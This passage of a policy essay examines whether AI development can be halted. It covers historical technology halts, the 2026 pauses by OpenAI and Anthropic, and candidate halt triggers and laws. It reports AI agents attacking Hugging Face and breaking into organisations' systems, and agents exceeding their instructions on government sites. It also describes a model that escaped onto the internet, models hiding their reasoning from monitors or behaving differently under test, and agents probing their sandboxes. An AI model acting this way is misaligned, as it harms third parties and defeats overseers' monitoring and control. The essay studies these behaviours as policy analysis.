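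Yudkowsky doubts that an incident would lead to anything useful. By September 2021, he noted, Covid had killed 600,000 Americans, and he saw no members of Congress treating it as a warning to prepare for a worse pandemic. He expects officials to respond to an AI disaster roughly as they did to the attacks of 11 September 2001, by demanding larger budgets and more power. The easiest measures for them to take would probably not be the ones that made AI safer. The United States reacted to those attacks on an enormous scale, including by invading Iraq, which had not carried them out.

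He is just as pessimistic about the developers. In one scenario he describes, an AI openly plans to escape human control before it has learned to hide such plans. Its developers train it until the plotting appears to stop, then congratulate themselves. But the AI may only have learned to conceal its plans, in which case the warning shot has left everyone falsely reassured.

Nate Soares, who then ran the research institute where Yudkowsky works, made a similar argument in 2022. He pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous or contagious in order to study them. Covid should have been a powerful warning about such work, wherever the virus came from, but governments had not banned it. If a pandemic could not lead to even that ban, Soares saw little reason to expect a smaller AI incident to halt a far more valuable technology.

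His example is now largely, though not entirely, out of date. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, and his administration linked the order to the theory that Covid had escaped from a laboratory. So the warning did have an effect, but only after about five years and a change of government, and an AI takeoff might not allow that much time.

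Covid also shows that governments can act quickly and at great cost. American regulators authorised a vaccine eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Governments closed schools, offices and borders. World output fell by about 3% in 2020, whereas the IMF had forecast growth of 3.3%, so the world lost about 6% of a year's output. The one-year AI pause in the earlier example cost 7.6%. Governments did not choose all of the Covid loss, since many frightened people would have stayed at home anyway. Even so, the response suggests that governments will sometimes accept losses on this scale.

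Governments prepared badly for the next pandemic once the deaths had slowed. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares, because a warning shot is by definition a disaster that ends before the worst happens. An AI incident that was still killing people might well lead to an immediate shutdown of the system responsible. Stopping the training of its successors for a year would be more like pandemic preparation, and governments would have to do it after the emergency had passed.

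### Four earlier halts

Hypothetical accidents can take the argument only so far. People have stopped other technologies, at very different costs.

| What stopped | Trigger | Money at stake | Who ordered it | How long it lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | Scientists' own fears about planned work | Research grants; almost no industry yet | Leading biologists, by open letter | About 7 months, 1974–75 | Scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference |
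| US funding for some gain-of-function research | Accidents at government laboratories | 21 research projects | The White House | 3 years and 2 months, 2014–17 | Officials introduced a review of risky proposals |
| Flights of the Boeing 737 MAX | Two crashes that killed 346 people | More than $18 billion, by Boeing's estimate | National aviation regulators | 20 months in the US, 2019–20 | Boeing changed the software and regulators approved it |
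| Production of ozone-destroying chemicals | Scientific evidence of damage to the ozone layer | Goods and services worth perhaps $28 billion a year in the US | Governments, by treaty | Permanent; main chemicals gone by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 elsewhere | Companies switched to substitutes |

In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but he held off after other scientists objected. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different organisms. They had no power to enforce this, but Berg later wrote that everyone had complied. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the risk.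 Grace sees this as a case of gradual escalation, because it began with a few worried people and some scientists opposed it to the end.

Gain-of-function researchers had also stopped voluntarily, for about a year from January 2012, after two teams made a deadly bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The government acted later, after a run of accidents at American laboratories in the summer of 2014. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government storeroom, though nobody fell ill. That October the White House paused new funding for work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. Officials later exempted ten of the 21 projects that the pause halted.

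The 737 MAX shows how people can miss a warning shot even when the danger is measurable. A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, after faulty sensor readings led the aircraft's software to push its nose down repeatedly. In December, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. The agency told pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing another 157 people.

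China grounded the MAX the next day, and Europe and many other countries followed within another day. The FAA still said it saw no basis for a grounding. It was almost alone by the time it grounded the plane on 13 March, citing new evidence that linked the two crashes. Each regulator that acted had made it harder for the next one to wait, which is how Grace expects a group to leave a smoky room. The MAX then stayed grounded for 20 months while Airbus, Boeing's main rival, kept selling and delivering aircraft. No company would have chosen that for itself, but the regulators could impose it because their job was to keep passengers safe and they didn't have to protect Boeing's market share.

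The ozone case took much longer. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. America's National Academy of Sciences supported the theory in 1976, and Grace notes that several countries then banned some uses. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. At first the treaty only required rich countries to halve their CFC production by the end of the century. Later amendments banned production and provided money to help poorer countries comply.

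DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, promised in 1975 to stop production if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by damaging the ozone layer. It did not say what would count as reputable evidence. In early March 1988 it told a group of senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. Less than three weeks later, after a panel of scientists reported that ozone was already declining over much of the world, DuPont announced that it would phase CFCs out. CFCs made up only about 2% of its sales, and it expected to sell the substitutes. A developer such as Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from its newest models, would find a pause much harder.

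### What high stakes changed

Large sums of money did not prevent a halt in any of the four cases, but they seem to have changed what it took to cause one. An open letter was enough to make biologists stop the DNA experiments, though nobody had yet observed any harm. The White House paused gain-of-function funding after accidents that made no one ill. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX only after 346 people had died, although the FAA had quantified the risk three months before the second crash. Governments took 13 years from the first warning to agree on a treaty limiting CFCs worldwide.

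In both of the expensive cases, someone other than the manufacturers could order a halt, and customers had alternatives. Airlines could fly other aircraft, and refrigerator makers could redesign their products for new chemicals. AI customers could similarly keep using existing models. Aviation differed from AI, however, because regulators had decades of experience grounding aircraft before the MAX flew, and officials needed no new powers to ground it in 2019.

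All four halts were also narrow. Biologists postponed two kinds of experiment, and aviation regulators grounded one family of aircraft. Even CFCs supported goods and services worth only $28 billion a year, about 0.6% of American output in 1987. A halt during a slow takeoff could cost the world more than ten times that share of its output. None of these cases shows what people do when the technology is driving growth across the whole economy. The DNA moratorium may have been easy partly because it came early. Genentech, the first large company built on the technique, was founded only in 1976, and its investors might have been less willing to wait for a conference.

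The cases suggest that people who want AI development to halt in response to early warnings should seek the halt before much money is at stake, or else make sure that someone with legal power and no stake in the product can order it. Four cases can't prove this, especially since all of them ended in a halt. To find out whether high stakes prevent halts, one would also have to count the times people saw a danger and carried on. Fossil fuels are an example. Governments have accepted for decades that burning them warms the planet, and the world still burns enormous quantities, though no one has found a cheap way to stop all at once.

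Leaded petrol is harder to classify. In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning after making the additive at a refinery in New Jersey. Newspapers covered the deaths widely, some cities banned the fuel, and in May 1925 its maker stopped selling it while a government committee investigated. The committee studied garage workers and drivers for a few months and found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that harm might appear after longer use and asked for more research. Sales resumed in 1926. The United States began to phase the fuel out in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

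## What set off the pauses of 2026, and what they cost

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work, although no law or agreement required them to. Both companies had tens of billions of dollars in yearly sales, so their pauses are the best evidence so far of what developers do when they see a danger and have a lot of money to lose.

### What stopped and what continued

The first training pauses followed the attack on Hugging Face in mid-July. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped using its frontier models on research computers for any task in which they could run code or use tools connected to the internet. It then checked each task before resuming it. OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, and postponed its largest planned run of that kind.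 It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

In late July, Anthropic revealed that three of its own models had broken into the computer systems of three organisations during tests, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*. A month later, in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

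*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October. On 28 September, during that pause, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Last, Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run.

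| Developer and date | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | How long, and what would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Internal use of frontier models for tasks with code or internet access | Other internal use; sales | Varied; OpenAI approved each task separately |
| OpenAI, before 18 August | The same attack, and signs that its next model, Astra, was dangerously good at hacking | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Sales | Two weeks; more secure research systems and wider monitoring |
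| OpenAI, until 28 August | The same | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Smaller training runs and tests; sales | Until OpenAI had more evidence that its models behaved and its safeguards worked |
| Anthropic, summer | Followed its models' intrusions during tests | External hacking tests and some higher-risk training | Other training; sales | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | Security work; sales | 11 days; tighter security and no internet access |
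| OpenAI, reported 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests | The model's October release | Sales of earlier models | No date set |
| Anthropic, November to January | No incident; Anthropic wanted better security and alignment | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller research projects; sales | At least six weeks; Anthropic must be satisfied with its progress |

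Alignment, in the last row, means making a model's goals and behaviour match what people intend.

Only one of the seven pauses kept a product off the market. The others affected training or internal use, which outsiders can hardly see. The longest pause of the year, which isn't in the table, held back a release rather than training or internal use. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had kept a model called Mythos from release between February and June. He thought the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

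### What made the companies stop

OpenAI's September pause began five days before the public learned of it. OpenAI later said it had resumed training "11 days" after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and counting back from 1 October gives a start date of 20 September. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) instead puts the decision on Friday 25 September, a few hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching government websites during the summer. Early news reports suggested that the pause was a response to those incidents, but the incidents probably explain the timing of the announcement better than the pause itself.

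Those incidents were fairly mild. In one, agents reposted elsewhere online information that the Securities and Exchange Commission had already made public. In another, they found keys for retrieving government data at the Department of Education but collected only public information. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI, said agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had also tried and failed to hack the department's website. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Altman said the attack on Hugging Face was still the most severe event the company had seen.

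Yet OpenAI stopped more of its work in September than it had after Hugging Face, even though people often become used to warnings. It may have been alarmed that a model had again reached the internet, despite security improvements OpenAI had made over the summer partly to prevent that. This also means that the first pause had not fixed the problem.

A danger threshold that OpenAI had named in advance helped set off a pause in the summer. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, includes a "Critical" level for hacking. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached that level. The strictest controls then applied to the model, and much of the work on it had to wait for more secure computers. OpenAI took these steps without waiting for Astra to cause an accident. The delay was short because the threshold specified the security Astra needed, and OpenAI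 was then able to provide it. OpenAI began rolling Astra out to customers on 3 September.

OpenAI also introduced a much smaller trigger, which might matter more in a fast-moving emergency. Automated monitors watch what its models are doing and pass suspicious activity to an AI investigator. If a serious alert reaches the staff and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they should pause the activity, Help Net Security reports. Pausing is therefore the default, whereas the students in Latané and Darley's smoke-filled room carried on with their questionnaire unless one of them decided to act. The rule covers only single activities, though, and nobody has to stop a whole training programme after a certain number of alerts.

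Even these monitors could miss a model that hides its intentions. OpenAI found in 2025 that a model that knows it is being watched can learn to write reasoning that conceals its intentions, according to The Straits Times. Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo fear this kind of deception most, but none of the pauses followed a clear case of it.

Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted Anthropic's November delay, and that the company wanted time "primarily" to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. The delay had already appeared in the prospectus of 26 October, at least five weeks before he announced it.

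Still, in his September essay, Amodei gave the attack on Hugging Face as one of two reasons for slowing down, and said every frontier developer should act as if it had happened to them. His other reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He worried that within 6–12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. So the attack directly triggered OpenAI's pause, while for Anthropic it was a warning that made a later, planned delay more likely.

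### How the call to slow down spread

Employees called for a slowdown before chief executives did. After the July incidents, more than 1,000 people in the technology industry signed a petition asking the American government to support a coordinated slowdown in developing the most advanced AI. The signatories recognised the problem described in models of companies racing each other, since they wanted a government to help everyone slow down together.

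When OpenAI announced its summer pauses on 18 August, Altman said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. He added that the company remained committed to making its most advanced capabilities widely available. PYMNTS contrasted OpenAI with Meta in an article headlined *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

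Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September. He thought the 2023 proposal for a six-month pause had made little sense, because models then were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. He compared studying them to solve alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He argued that current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, so a slowdown would now give researchers useful work to do.

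This is close to Christiano's argument that imperfect early systems give people a chance to learn. But Amodei had more to gain from a slowdown in 2026 than in 2023. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Karpf wants the public to stop trusting companies to regulate themselves, whether or not Amodei's concern is sincere. The Hugging Face attack is fairly good evidence for Amodei's reasoning about weak models, which could be right even if it suited his company.

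Altman replied almost immediately, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He also supported giving independent evaluators access to AI systems, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, backed the idea too, but President Trump did not. After OpenAI's second pause, Trump said that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" and that people who wanted to stop its progress felt that way because it was leading China.

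The two companies also faced pressure from their own staff. UA.News reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the companies of "racing headlong toward a self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

The chief executives had agreed to less than a pause. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The only step he took alone was to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI promised the same. Mowshowitz called both promises excellent. He thinks the companies have since given evaluators less access than they offered, because they have valuable secrets to protect, but he still considers the access they did give worthwhile.

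Amodei thinks good practices spread between AI companies partly through hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says in his second essay that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates mention safety mainly to seem like a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about what recruits want.

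Competition for staff might lead a rival to admit evaluators, which is a small concession, but a long halt would be much harder to spread this way. A company that stopped training would have less to offer ambitious engineers, and some of them might leave for one that was still training.

On 30 November Amodei published his second essay, which announced the pretraining delay and proposed a law. A few hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a statement. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Altman and Brockman complained that they increasingly had to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards, and gave the September pause as an example. They were describing the uncertainty in Fudenberg and Koh's models, where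 firms that can't see whether a rival has stopped go further than they otherwise would.

The companies kept releasing models between the two essays. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, then Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and Google released a model in mid-November. But according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic held back some newer models from general release until it had better tools for detecting misuse.

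In 2026, the companies' pauses followed their own problems and schedules, whereas in the earlier example of five alarmed companies, each pause led the next company to pause. Agreement and the promise to admit evaluators did spread quickly from company to company, but on 30 November neither OpenAI nor Google matched Anthropic's delay.

Some politicians concluded that statements were not enough. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wrote in response to Amodei's second essay, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." He and Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) also reports that AI safety experts thought Amodei's proposals would not stop the most dangerous advances.

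### What the pauses cost in time and money

In August, OpenAI said that tighter security had caused "significant costs and delays" to its frontier research, Help Net Security reports. In November, it said that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". It didn't quantify either. OpenAI had a reason to emphasize the competitive harm in November, because it was arguing that shared standards should protect careful companies from falling behind.

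The time lost is easier to estimate. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks in the summer and 11 days in September, or 25 of the roughly 80 days between the Hugging Face attack and 1 October. A company that lost 25 days in every 80 would take about 45% longer to complete the same training (80 ÷ 55 ≈ 1.45). OpenAI expects to pause again as problems emerge, and repeated pauses could slow a developer noticeably even if each one looks trivial. The estimate is rough because the two pauses covered somewhat different models, and smaller experiments continued during the first.

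Monitoring may end up delaying work more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. With a fixed number of chips, the company could do only 83% as much work with those models (1 ÷ 1.2). Over a year, it would lose the equivalent of about 61 days of monitored work, compared with 11 days for the September pause. OpenAI can avoid some of the delay by buying more chips.

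Anthropic's main cost is likely to be delayed sales. Suppose its run rate kept growing as fast as it did in October, when it rose by $10 billion to $81 billion, all the growth depended on the next pretrained model, and a six-week delay pushed everything back by six weeks.

| How sales would have grown | Effect of a six-week delay |
|---|---|
| By $10 billion of run rate each month | About $14 billion less revenue in each later year |
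| By 14% each month, as in October | About 17% less revenue at every later date |

Both rows overstate the loss. Existing models were still attracting customers, and Amodei says in a note to his essay that smaller research projects will recover some of the lost time, though by no means all. Even $14 billion is only about a tenth of the cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held in June. The second row is more relevant to a slow takeoff because it shows how the cost of a fixed delay rises with the growth rate. At 2% a month, the same six weeks would cost less than 3% of later revenue.

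Idle chips could add to the cost. Anthropic's cloud contracts come to roughly $5–7 billion over six weeks if the company spreads its payments evenly over their term, but it could use most of those chips for other work, so it probably lost a small part of that sum.

Besides changing its schedules, Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees from improving capabilities to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and over 100 more were to follow, including some who led capability work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The company pays these people either way, but it gives up the progress they would otherwise have made on more powerful models. In return, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, though outsiders can't tell from that number how many were serious.

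OpenAI could also point to specific results from its September pause. Teams of its own AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, including one in a program that many other companies use. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another outside group that studies AI safety, reported that they had found further weaknesses during a trial review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the patches.

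### What investors and rivals did

OpenAI has no publicly traded shares, so only Anthropic's can show whether a pause frightened investors. Anthropic's shares were up about 8%, at $98.85, in early trading on 30 November, according to Reuters figures cited in the industry newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026). The gain had roughly doubled by the end of the day.

Besides the wider rebound in AI stocks, buying by index funds may also have raised Anthropic's share price on 30 November. Tech Trenches notes that the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever Amodei wrote. The October prospectus had already disclosed the delay, and the offering still set a record. The record offering is therefore better evidence than the share price on 30 November that investors will tolerate a short delay.

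The loss of competitive position could be larger. Amodei called the extra time "very substantial in a race". If Anthropic had a three-month lead over its American rivals, six weeks would use up about half of it, and between an eighth and a quarter of a 6–12 month lead over Chinese developers.

Google's November release could have taken some of Anthropic's customers, but the delay would not have caused those losses. Even without the delay, Anthropic would have had no new pretrained model to sell in November, because pretraining was only due to start that month. Any customers it loses because of the delay will leave later in 2027, if a rival has a better model during the weeks when Anthropic's should have been on sale. By then, it will be hard to separate the effect of the six-week delay from that of other changes.

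### Opinion before the summer

Politicians who wanted a pause could already claim public support. In 2023 YouGov found that about 60% to 70% of Americans supported a six-month pause on some AI development, depending on the question. The research group Rethink Priorities found 51% in favour of the same idea and 25% against. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, published a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible.

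All of these polls were taken before the attack on Hugging Face, so they can't show whether the incidents of 2026 changed people's minds. Pollsters also asked about a pause without saying what it would cost. Someone who supports a pause in general may feel differently if it means giving up 7.6% of next year's income, so pollsters would need to include the cost in their questions during a slow takeoff.

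Despite public support, the people who study a long halt have never thought it likely. The AI Futures Project gave even its own Plan A only a 5–20% chance, though Plan A is a much more ambitious agreement than a company's decision to stop for six weeks.

### How much the pauses prove

In 2026, companies with very large revenue paused, each acting alone, which showed that competition does not always prevent a leading developer from briefly stopping its newest training runs. OpenAI stopped twice within about three months. Anthropic delayed a model even though no incident forced it to and it was about to ask investors for more than $80 billion. The pauses also fit the view that a gradual takeoff gives people chances to respond. Imperfect agents caused alarm before they could do great damage, and engineers used the pauses to repair real faults.

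A company that cared only about profit might have done much the same, though. An agent that attacks other firms exposes its developer to lawsuits and regulators, and a thief who stole Anthropic's next model could sell it or give it away, so it is good business to fix such problems before a big training run. The pauses resemble a factory stopping a production line to repair a dangerous machine, expecting to make more goods afterwards. None of the seven pauses required a company to give up a profitable product permanently, or to stop at a set level of capability until people outside the company were satisfied.

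Restarting was also each company's own decision. OpenAI resumed when it was satisfied with its safeguards, and Anthropic will decide in January whether it is satisfied with its own. According to Diario TI, Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. A company risks less by starting a pause it can end whenever it likes, which probably made these pauses easier to begin. For the same reason, they are weak evidence of whether a company would stay stopped as its losses grew.

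Pausing was also much easier economically than it would be in a slow takeoff, because world growth was ordinary and no pause lasted long enough to threaten jobs or public budgets. Trump opposed a national slowdown, but he did not have to give up a boom to accept OpenAI's pause. During a boom, ministers and lenders would have had stronger reasons to complain, but also more evidence of what AI could do, and perhaps more frightening incidents to consider.

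The pauses are good evidence that a frontier developer can stop for several weeks to fix a fault, but weak evidence about a halt of a year or more. Anthropic's decision in January will be more informative than its first delay. If its security work is unfinished and Google or OpenAI has moved ahead, extending the delay will hurt Anthropic more than starting it did, and investors who accepted a six-week delay may not have expected it to last twelve weeks.

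## Rules that would set off a halt, and who could enforce them

In January Anthropic will judge its own security work and decide whether to begin pretraining. A rule agreed beforehand would name the condition for a halt, and could let someone outside the company judge whether it has been met. It is hard to find a condition that people can measure and that will appear before general AI does.

### Possible triggers

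| Trigger | What people would measure | Who would measure it | How a company could get round it | Would it come before general AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Scores on tests of hacking, biology and similar skills | The developer, licensed testers or a government agency | Test the model without its best tools, or redefine the level | Probably; OpenAI's hacking threshold already has |
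| AI's share of AI research | How much of the work AI does, or how much faster research goes | The developer, with outside evaluators checking | Keep a person nominally in charge of each task | Yes, if the limit is well below 100% |
| No safety case | Whether the developer has shown that its next step is acceptably safe | A regulator or outside assessors | Write a polished report, or find lenient assessors | Yes; it applies from the day the rule starts |
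| Serious incident | Damage, or an AI exceeding its permitted limits | The developer, the victims and investigators | Hide the incident or relabel it | Perhaps not; a deceptive AI might behave well until too late |
| Growth or job losses | Output, wages and unemployment | Government statisticians | Blame something other than AI | Uncertain; perhaps only once AI can do most work |

Capability thresholds are the most familiar rules for setting off a halt, and OpenAI's "Critical" level delayed work on Astra before the model had caused any accident. But a test shows only what the testers managed to get a model to do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to become more aware of when people are testing them, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

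A limit on AI's share of research would aim more directly at recursive self-improvement. If AI did a share a of the work instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, research would go 1/(1 − a) times as fast. One could then estimate the time left before an explosion from Christiano's rough numbers, in which each doubling of research speed takes half as long as the one before.

| Share of research that AI does | Speed of research | Time left |
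|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 12 months |
| 75% | 4 times | 6 months |
| 87.5% | 8 times | 3 months |
| 93.75% | 16 times | 6 weeks |

A limit of 90% would leave less than three months, though it sounds cautious. The share is also hard to define. Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), but if AI were doing 80% of all the research, the company should be moving five times as fast. WPXI reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought AI was much of the reason. A trigger set at a doubling of speed might therefore already be close to being met.

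The effect of an incident rule would depend heavily on its wording. The attack on Hugging Face would not have triggered a rule that counted deaths, but a rule that counted break-ins at other organisations would have stopped OpenAI in July 2026 and Anthropic soon afterwards. If one company's incident halted the whole industry, every developer would have a reason to worry about its rivals' safety, but a careless company could also stop its careful competitors with no extra penalty to itself.

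With all these triggers, developers continue until someone shows that the condition has been met. Under a safety-case rule, a developer must instead stop unless it can show that the next step is safe. Gan reports a worked example from the AI Futures Project in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk, lowering the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%.

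How well the rule works depends on the assessors. Mowshowitz doesn't know how a law could require a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game if they tried. He points out that Anthropic already has a safety framework written for a California law in addition to its own policy, so a company can satisfy the law with one document and keep its real plans in another.

### Why a growth trigger might fire too late

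No prominent proposal for a halt seems to use economic growth or job losses as its trigger. Christiano suggested 10% world growth only as a bet with Yudkowsky, and the growth limit in Plan A takes effect long after AI has begun to transform the economy.

In a slow takeoff, a growth trigger might work. If world output grew by 10%, 16%, 22% and 29% in successive years, a 10% trigger would fire once statisticians had published the first year's figure, with most of the four-year doubling still to come. But nobody can know in advance that the takeoff will be slow. If Yudkowsky is right, the trigger never fires, and if Besiroglu is right, it may fire only when AI can do most human work.

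A growth trigger could also fire by mistake. The American economy grew at an annual rate of about 35% in the third quarter of 2020, because businesses were reopening after the first Covid lockdowns. Unemployment figures come out monthly and would give a faster signal, but ordinary recessions raise unemployment too. Governments would find economic figures more useful for estimating the cost of an imminent halt than for deciding when to begin one.

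### Amodei's five principles

In his November essay, Amodei proposes a federal law based on five principles. According to UA.News, companies would have to assess the risks before each new training run, before using a model internally and before selling it, and would have to report serious incidents publicly. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for biological and hacking dangers, loss of control and threats to national security. The regulator could ban the release of a model it found too dangerous.

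Under the third principle, the law would require embedded evaluators like those Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September, who would check whether each company followed its own rules. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in some banks. The evaluators couldn't halt anything themselves, but a regulator would need somebody like them to know how much research AI was doing or whether a safety report was honest.

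The fourth principle is the speed limit on self-improvement, a longer and compulsory version of Anthropic's 14-day wait. After a company trained a significantly more powerful model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, which absorb neutrons to keep a chain reaction under control.

The comparison is apt because a fixed wait matters more as research gets faster. The table extends Christiano's series of 6, 3 and 1.5 months to six doublings of research speed and assumes each doubling needs one new model.

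| Wait after each model | Time for six doublings | Most generations possible in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8 months | No limit |
| 14 days (Anthropic's experiment) | 14.6 months | 26 |
| 60 days | 23.6 months | 6 |
| 90 days | 29.6 months | 4 |

A 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, even if AI could build its successor in an afternoon. The real delay would be shorter than the table shows, since older models could keep doing research during each wait. A company might also avoid the rule by improving its models in steps too small to count as "significantly more powerful".

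Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, finds Anthropic's own 14-day wait almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that self-improvement would need six more generations of Claude to become extremely dangerous, in which case the six waits would total 84 days. Anthropic has said it might lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

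Amodei's fifth principle comes closest to a halt. A law could limit the computing power companies use to make AI more capable, or block the training and use of any model that passed a set level of capability without matching safety improvements. He prefers the second and would let an agency set the levels. The first would be easier to check because inspectors can count chips, but better methods let a company do more with the same chips.

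A capability limit avoids that problem, but nobody can fully test a model before training it. The agency would have to estimate the next model's abilities from the last one's, or test the model at intervals during training. Even then, some abilities might appear only late in training.

### OpenAI's rising limit

In OpenAI's statement of the same day, Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. OpenAI therefore proposes to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limit would rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. At each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going further. At the first threshold, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what the AI was doing.

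The proposed measure is perplexity, which Pachocki had described eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model predicts each token, a small piece of text, from the tokens before it. If p is the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next, its log-perplexity is the average of −log p over a large body of text not used in its training. A lower score means better predictions. The third column below converts each score to a typical probability, e^(−score), assuming natural logarithms.

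| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI says appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major advances in hacking and mathematics |
| Models still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

A small change in the score can therefore bring a large change in ability. After OpenAI upgraded to a model at about 0.76, it began answering long-standing mathematical questions one after another, The Free Press Journal reports. Pachocki admits that OpenAI doesn't know which new abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and may not be testing for them. He thinks AI could bring a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He wants developers to promise not to cross a shared limit until they reach a definite milestone,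 such as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.

Pachocki lists the measure's weaknesses himself, as Mint's *Explained* reports. Companies use different test data, so their scores aren't comparable. Even on the same text, the score depends on how a company divides it into tokens. A model whose total for a passage is 175 scores 0.70 if the company divides the passage into 250 tokens and 0.875 if it uses 200. Companies could correct for this by measuring per character, but it would be harder to catch a company that had trained its model on the test text.

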